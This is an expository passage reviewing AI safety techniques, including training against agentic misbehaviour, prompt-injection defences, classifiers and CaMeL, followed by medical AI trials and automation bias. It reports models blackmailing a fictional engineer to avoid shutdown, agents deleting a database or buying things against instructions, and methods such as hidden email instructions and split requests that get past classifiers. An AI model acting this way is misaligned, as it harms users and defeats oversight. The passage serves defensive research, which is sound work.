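Filtering appears to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* describes filtering unsafe web text, rewriting some of it to be safer and adding examples of refusal to the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked models made this way and found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a filter can find the few documents that contain precise scientific facts, but that a model can learn rudeness or compliance with harmful requests from almost any text.

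Adversarial training targets the behaviour directly. People or programs search for inputs that make the model fail, add those inputs to the training data with the correct response, and train the model again. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). The system had to continue short pieces of fiction without describing an injury, and a classifier blocked any continuation that broke this rule. Redwood trained the classifier on failures that contractors had found, some with a software tool.

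The project targeted failures too rare to measure by checking outputs by hand. Reviewers could establish a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 failures over 300 million outputs. Redwood therefore also measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure. Adversarial training of the classifier raised this time from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, and did not reduce ordinary performance. A patient attacker would still have found a failure within an hour.

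### Training that carries over to new situations

More recent work has shown that a model can learn to pass a safety test without becoming safer in other situations. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. Its main test used fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate at which it did so.

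| Additional training | Amount of text | Harmful choices | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | – |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% | 32% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also discussing its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | 3% | 86% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% | 95% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% | 95% |

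The method in the second row is the closest to Redwood's approach. It had the smallest effect, even though every example showed the model turning down an opportunity much like those in the test. Explaining the reasons helped far more. The advice data matched the result of the largest set of similar dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user, not the model, had to decide what to do in those conversations. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the rate was 19%.

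They then ran a broader automated audit covering other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce these, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Training on a test can thus leave developers worse informed, because the model does well on the test while much of its misbehaviour elsewhere remains.

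Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failure to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model had to act on its own with software tools, it tended to revert to patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore added training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, none of which were aimed at the test scenarios. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

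In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much weaker test than the fine-tuning attacks on filtered models. The experiments do not show whether the training removed the tendency to blackmail or only suppressed it. They also cover only one company's models and a limited set of invented situations.

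Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training at Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many kinds of data to find some whose effects generalised. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Testers who judge a model by its answers and written reasoning may therefore find it harder to tell whether new training has changed how it decides or only how it responds to situations that resemble the test.

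## Attack tests of AI agents: filters, permissions and separated components

Unlearning and training-data filtering limit what a model knows, but an AI agent can do harm with ordinary knowledge. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can send email, run programs or make payments. Without changing the model, engineers can restrict what reaches it and what the agent may do.

### Instructions hidden in a message

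Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a contract, but an attacker wrote that email and hid a sentence in it telling the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of tokens. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest only as material to work on. The attack is dangerous because the assistant can both read the email and send messages. If it could not send anything, it could do little worse than give the user a bad answer.

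*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

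Even the lowest success rate, 0.5% per attempt, is high for an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 139 of them would give a 50% chance of at least one success. Successes in the contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. However, they could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

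### Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A filter is a second model that scores the text entering or leaving the main model and blocks it if the score is too high. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example, although they guard against a different attacker, a user who wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the developers listed the kinds of content that are forbidden and allowed, generated artificial examples from that list, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier screened the user's input and another screened the model's output.

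*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this first version required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Because each classifier checked only half of the conversation, attackers could disguise a request and its answer so that neither looked harmful alone. Two such attacks also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%, though a better disguise might reduce it less.

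Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. This improved security but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a cheap first stage that sends only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the latest version the first stage is a linear probe, which calculates

P(harmful) = σ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **a** is the list of activations that the guarded model has already computed, **w** and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the score to a probability. The probe needs only one multiplication and one addition per activation, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. The probe and the classifier make less similar errors than two separate classifiers do. This helps because safeguards that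 share training data or base models tend to fail together (Eslamimehr 2026, *SAGE*).

Anthropic paid people to attack each version. The table shows the number of high-risk attacks, which are those that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
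|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, input and output separate | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest system clearly costs less to run, and one refusal in 2,000 requests is a small burden. The gain in security is less certain. The measured rate of successful attacks fell by 73% from the last generation to the newest system, but a single success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.024 per 1,000, which is higher than the last generation's measured rate. Both systems use classifiers, so the figures do not measure the reduction relative to a model without one. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attacker in 1,736 hours found a method that worked on all eight questions against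 the newest system. Expert testers outside the paid programme found such methods against the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Prompt injection is harder to filter, because a hidden instruction can concern any subject and may look like ordinary correspondence. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences on newly written attacks, of which 17.5% succeeded against an undefended agent. Two filters, PromptArmor and a classifier based on the small language model DeBERTa, each reduced this to 7.5%. The agent still completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor, but only 40% with the DeBERTa classifier. A third defence, MELON, let 20% of attacks through and so gave no measurable protection.

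### Permissions, sandboxes and approvals

A permission is a rule about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. A sandbox is an environment from which the agent's programs cannot reach other files or networks. Both work whatever an attacker gets the model to attempt, as long as the agent has no way around them. For example, if the email assistant may save drafts but not send them, the hidden sentence cannot make it forward the mailbox, but the user has to send Bob's contract by hand.

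Telling the model to follow a rule does not have the same effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite two incidents that they do not attribute to an attacker. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) therefore divides the work between four components outside the model's control. A planner drafts actions, a gate approves or rejects them, an executor performs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. This protection can fail if agents can route approvals through one another.

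An approval must also cover one exact action. Otherwise, a hijacked assistant could get permission to send the contract to Bob and then change the recipient. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by using a secret key to compute a code from the full request, including the recipient, the document and its version. Only a trusted executor can reach the email service. The executor recomputes the code before sending and refuses if anything has changed or the approval has already been used. A separate gateway keeps confidential documents away from the model, which receives a short summary and a reference number instead.

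Ma and Schmid tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated office, banking and travel tools while reading data that contains hidden instructions. The system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.6%, a 98% reduction. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 70% to 61%. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that is easier to hijack than current ones, so the percentage-point drop in successful attacks would probably be smaller with a current model.

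Approvals also stop being an enforced limit if users approve everything, which Willison warns they start to do when they face constant requests for confirmation. Permissions can be too broad to help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a version of the permission system Progent on five models. This version was adapted for agents that work through a command shell, a single tool that can do almost anything on a computer. The paper found no clear reduction in attacks, and task completion fell by 64% to 75% on three of the four models on which it was measured.

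### CaMeL: a plan that the data cannot change

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant into two models, one that can use tools and one that reads untrusted text. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into CaMeL, which would handle the request about Bob as follows.

1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the latest email, extract Bob's address from it, and send the contract to that address.
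2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model reads the email. It has no tools and can return only what the program asked for, in this case an email address. The hidden sentence about forwarding the mailbox has no effect, because the program contains no such step.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to see it. The address came from an email, so it is untrusted, as is anything calculated from it.
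5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies that tool's rule. The rule for sending might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the address is unknown, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

Fixing the plan in advance protects the sequence of actions but not the values used in them. An attacker could hide a sentence giving a false new address for Bob, and the second model might treat it as correct. The program would then follow the plan but send the contract to the attacker. The labels and rules in the last two steps are meant to prevent this.

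### Security and lost work on AgentDojo

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, pairing each with nine attacks. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the fixed plan but no data-flow rules, and none of 588 succeeded with the rules on. But in runs without attacks, the rules cut the share of tasks completed from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5.

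On these figures, the rules prevented few attacks and caused a large loss of work. One reason they prevented so few is that 97 of the 144 pairings needed an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, so the fixed plan alone stopped them. An attacker who knew about the fixed plan would try to corrupt the values instead, and the rules would then matter more.

Legitimate tasks fail because many of them require acting on outside information. For example, someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill expects it to use the account number printed on the bill. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) reports the same trade-off in a related design with stricter checks. No attack of the type tested succeeded on AgentDojo, but the checks reduced task completion from 53% to 29%. The system also keeps the labels on stored information, so a false account number read on Monday is still treated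 as untrusted when the user asks for a payment on Tuesday.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that recovers most of the lost work by letting the plan mark a specific value as trustworthy. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without rules, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A rule about sources cannot distinguish the original contents from the attacker's, because the user wanted the agent to follow the file.

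More capable models lose less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. They used CaMeL's fixed plans but not its data-flow rules. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
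| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that beat CaMeL in the middle column crossed from one agent to another. A coordinating agent would put text from a web page into its request to a messaging agent, which treated the text as an instruction from its user. The extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the second agent's planner never receives the data.

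In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures came from plans that did not cover what the agent found.

GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attack, even though it scored zero without any defence. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and public, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to their target have beaten every leading model in large contests. The benchmark can therefore no longer measure how much CaMeL would help a model that already scores zero.

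Planning in advance is hardest when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for every situation it could foresee, such as a pop-up blocking the page. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could not add steps, but they could use a fake button to steer the agent into a branch the planner had written for another purpose. Data-flow rules are hard to apply here because the same click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

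### What filters and rules leave open

A filter estimates whether a text is harmful, so some attacks will get through, and attackers can search for them. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as security for this reason. A structural rule, such as "no email may add a step to the plan", applies however an attack is worded. On the new attacks in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let 2.5% through and PromptArmor 7.5%, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks, compared with 90% for PromptArmor. The results are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security may be only two attacks.

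The rule's guarantee covers only what the rule mentions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps: CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, does not prevent manipulated output, and can leak information through side channels such as timing. For example, if the user asks only for a summary, a hidden sentence could make the assistant describe an urgent message as unimportant without breaking any rule. The software that enforces the rules can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss information revealed by a step the program skips, and that retries can leak a secret piece by piece. In *INFUSE*'s shell tests, a control modelled on CaMeL gave no clear protection, though this may not hold for other versions.

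Filters and data-flow rules therefore suit different harms. Data-flow rules cannot help when a user asks about weapons, because the user is the attacker and the answer itself does the damage, so that case needs a filter. For the email assistant, a rule protects better against actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a contract to a new address. A filter can reduce misleading summaries, where an occasional miss does less harm.

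### Scientist AI: a predictor as the guard

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious filter called "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely events are without having goals of its own. Before an agent acted, a guardrail would check the action's risk, as a robot's shield does, but it would use a general learned predictor instead of a written model of the environment. For the email assistant, the predictor might assign a high probability to a stranger misusing the contract, even if no rule covered the address.

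The case for this design is that an agent trained to achieve outcomes may learn to deceive people or protect itself when that helps it succeed, while a system trained only to predict accurately would have no outcome to pursue by lying. *AI Safety* (2026) describes "consequence-invariant" training, which is meant to keep the predictor from favouring answers for the effects they would have. If this works, a developer could trust a predictor used as the guard more than the agent it checks.

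One objection is that people want systems that act, so they will build agents around the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which develops the theory, accepts that the combined system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. It proposes adding a guardrail to the predictor, because releasing it without one could lead to misuse. The guardrail protects people only if developers keep it in place, and the predictor itself cannot ensure that they do.

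The theorems in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) imply that a Scientist AI screening prompts for a more powerful agent cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. But if such a guard needed about as much computing power as the agent, a developer who had one would have less reason to use the untrusted agent. This objection is strongest for answering questions, which the Scientist AI could do directly. An agent would still be useful for long tasks with tools, though the guard would then have to foresee the effects of many steps.

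Support for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports the closest experiments, which tested agents with guardrails that used a model's predictions about whether an action would lead to a risky state. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not consistently make the agents safer. Blocking actions based on the predictions helped some models in some environments, but it could reduce task completion and required much more computing. The results show that adding predictions to an agent is not enough to make it safe, but they do not refute the idea that a predictor without goals would be more honest, because the predictors were not trained in the way Bengio proposes.

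## Clinical trials and user experiments: AI in a fixed role with a human check

A guard like Scientist AI would have to judge any action an agent might take. Medical regulators instead authorise an AI system for one task, defined in writing, and leave everything else to people. Hospitals already work this way, so researchers have been able to test the arrangement on patients, including in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

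### Intended use and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which covers its purpose, users and patients. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). The product's label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, restricts it to health care providers testing adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They must use the Topcon NW400 camera. The label excludes pregnant patients, people with blurred vision or other symptoms, and anyone who has had laser treatment of the retina.

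Most of these limits are advisory, because the software cannot detect whether a patient is pregnant or has blurred vision. It does enforce a limit on image quality by giving no result for poor photographs.

The law on intended use is aimed mainly at the seller. The US federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) bases a device's intended use on the objective intent of those responsible for its label, which their advertising or the device's design may reveal. A company that advertised an adult eye test for children would therefore give it a new intended use, but merely knowing that doctors use it on children would not be enough.

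The maker also needs authorisation for significant changes, and the evidence required depends on the change. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021) records the clearance of an IDx-DR version with a new user interface. The maker showed that untrained operators could take good photographs with it, and relied on the original trial as evidence of accuracy. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the maker ran for a cheaper handheld camera, which captures less of the retina, with patients at eight primary care practices.

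The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company include a plan for future changes to a learned model in its original application, because a separate application for every update would discourage improvements. The plan lists the changes, explains how the company will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their likely effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which modifications still need a new submission.

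For example, a plan might allow retraining on photographs from new clinics if the updated model still detects 87% of cases in a reserved set of images. Patients would get improvements sooner, but a test on recorded cases would replace a new trial, and such tests can overstate how well a model works in clinics. An almost identical version of IDx-DR detected 97% of cases in a laboratory data set, but IDx-DR later detected 87% in primary care.

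### The pivotal trial of IDx-DR

The lower figure comes from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices in 2017. Participants were at least 22 years old, had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and reported no persistent visual symptoms. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. If three attempts failed, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried up to three more times.

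The system reported that it had detected more than mild disease, that it had not, or that the images were too poor to judge. Expert photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three specialist graders decided by majority vote whether disease was present.

IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (a sensitivity of 87%) and cleared 556 of the 621 people without it (a specificity of 89.5%). Specificity was 90.7% after the researchers corrected for having recruited extra high-risk patients. The system gave no result for 33 of the 852 people the graders had assessed (4%), and almost a quarter of patients needed eye drops.

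The 25 missed cases matter more than the 65 false alarms. An eye doctor examines everyone the system flags and can correct a false alarm, but no specialist looks at the photographs it clears. Most of the misses were less urgent cases, since the system flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

Ten of the 33 people without a result also had more than mild disease. The label tells clinics to retest patients who get no result or refer them to an eye doctor. If clinics referred them all, 183 of the 208 people with more than mild disease, or 88%, would reach a specialist. The test's safety therefore depends partly on what staff do when it gives no result.

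Sensitivity exceeded the 85% target agreed with the FDA, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%. IDx, the system's maker, funded the trial, although a contractor kept the software locked and held the results until the end.

The trial had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the test saves anyone's sight. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by looking directly into the eye, judged by the same grading standard as the trial but in different patients. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many patients the realistic alternative to this test is no test.

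### IDx-DR in everyday use

Results from a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, were less favourable. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients there, using photographs taken without pupil-dilating eye drops. For comparison, an ophthalmologist examined every patient after their pupils were dilated. The system gave no result for 571 patients (33%) because photographs were missing or of too poor quality. Among the others, its sensitivity was 90.2% and its specificity 83.0%.

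Of the 313 people with more than mild disease, the system flagged 165, wrongly cleared 18 and gave no result for 130. Counting every patient without a result as a failure lowers sensitivity to 52.7%, but this understates how well the test would work in a clinic that refers these patients. If all 130 saw an eye doctor, only 18 cases, or 5.8%, would go undetected. These referrals would add work, bringing the number of patients who need a specialist examination to 900 of 1,716, but the test would still spare ophthalmologists almost half of their examinations.

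In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) studied 875 patients at the same hospital over an overlapping period, and 36.6% got no result. Cataracts and small pupils were major causes. Among patients with pupils under 3 millimetres wide, only 32% got a result. With practice, a medical student's share of unreadable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 18.8% after a break of 196 days. Unlike the US trial, the study did not let staff retake photographs once the system had rejected them.

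*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* reports that between 3% and 24% of images were unreadable in deployments of several AI eye tests. False alarm rates also vary. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR found 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral but also flagged 191 of the 616 who did not.

Detection helps only patients who then get treatment. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 patients in New Orleans. They judged the test reliable, but 29.8% of those who tested positive missed their eye appointment. If patients missed appointments at that rate and the test had the sensitivity measured in the pivotal trial, only about 61 of every 100 people with the disease would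 be flagged and then see a specialist.

### Use outside the authorised purpose

Many of the Karlsburg patients would have fallen outside the US label, which does not bind a German hospital. The youngest was six, some had already had laser treatment, and staff photographed 47 with a Zeiss camera. In Hunfeld and colleagues' data, staff could not obtain usable photographs from 10.5% of all patients. The figure was about 34% for patients with laser-treated eyes and 40% for those photographed with the Zeiss camera. The differences may have other causes, because nobody assigned patients to cameras at random. The figures also don't measure how often the system gave a wrong result, which would be more dangerous than giving none.

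General-purpose chatbots have no such label, but people ask them about symptoms anyway. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name a likely condition and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, none of them authorised for diagnosis, while a control group used their usual sources. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

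Part of the problem was that users left out important symptoms or did not pick the right suggestion from the model's answers. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer one might ask better questions. But the result shows why regulators authorise a device for particular users as well as for a purpose. Testing the model alone would have predicted almost three times the success rate these users achieved.

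### MASAI: one radiologist or two

IDx-DR works without a specialist unless it flags a patient or cannot read the images. AI has a smaller role in Swedish breast screening, where it helps decide how much human attention each mammogram receives. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of specialists makes this hard to sustain in several countries.

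The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a way to reduce radiologists' workload. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on the images.

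*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds two years of follow-up. Its main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

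| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

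AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Both groups had almost the same number of false alarms, so most of the extra women recalled had cancer.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than that of standard screening. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the evidence by presenting the 12% as a proven reduction. The absolute difference was about one interval cancer for every 4,700 women screened.

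The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have made the two groups almost equally prone to cancer, so many of the other 65 would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have grown and become harder to treat by a later screening round. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would hurt the patient without any benefit. Every extra cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused harm. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78%.

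Some details suggest that much of the earlier detection was useful. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group than in the control group, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Among the interval cancers, the AI group had 38 large tumours, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 of the more aggressive types, compared with 59. These numbers are small, and only further screening rounds can show how many of the additional diagnoses helped.

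### Why the trials cannot isolate the limit

MASAI gives good evidence that, in these clinics, a radiologist working with Transpara can replace many second readings without a large rise in missed cancers. Because the trial compared two complete screening arrangements, it does not show how much safety came from restricting the AI's role. Measuring that would require a third group in which the AI cleared low-risk mammograms by itself.

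The trial also does not separate the effect of the risk score from that of the marks on the images. The marks may have produced all the extra detections, and some cancers in the single-reading group may have been missed because there was no second reader. The IDx-DR trial has a similar gap. It enrolled only patients who met its entry criteria, so it cannot show how many more errors the system would make on people excluded by the system's label.

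The MASAI results also come from version 1.7.0 of Transpara, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Regions with different equipment or less experienced staff would have to measure their own interval cancers to know whether the result holds for them.

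### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU AI Act requires a human check on high-risk systems. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

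Article 14 also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which is the main reason such a check may fail. The Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, but Article 14 sets no limit on how many of the system's errors they may miss.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how large the problem can be. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, and for each one showed them a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the wrong category.

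| Radiologists | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The task exaggerates the danger to patients, because neighbouring categories are easy to confuse and a wrong one does not always mean a missed cancer.

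The two columns matter separately, because an overseer can both correct the system's errors and spoil its right answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the person errs at a rate *r* when it is right and *w* when it is wrong. The person and the AI together then have an error rate of

(1 − *e*)*r* + *ew*

The AI alone has an error rate of *e*, so the human check reduces errors only if

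*e*(1 − *w*) > (1 − *e*)*r*

Using the figures for very experienced radiologists, the human check improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than 28% of cases. For inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is 51%. Real thresholds would be lower if overseers departed from correct advice less often than in this task. But the formula shows why a human check that helps with a poor system can make a good one less accurate, and why average accuracy alone is weak evidence of whether oversight helps.

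Language models add another difficulty because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The average score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. The gap was probably larger on the three flawed cases alone, since the second group's other three cases contained no errors. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

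### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. A legislature that would not let a flawed tool make decisions on its own may accept it because an official has the final say. The oversight rule then makes the tool look legitimate without making it much safer. It also shifts blame from the agency that bought the tool, and the company that sold it, to the official who failed to catch its error.

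The trial in Pakistan suggests that better training for overseers is not enough on its own, since its doctors had far more training than most officials are likely to get. But the trial had no untrained group, so training may still have prevented some errors.

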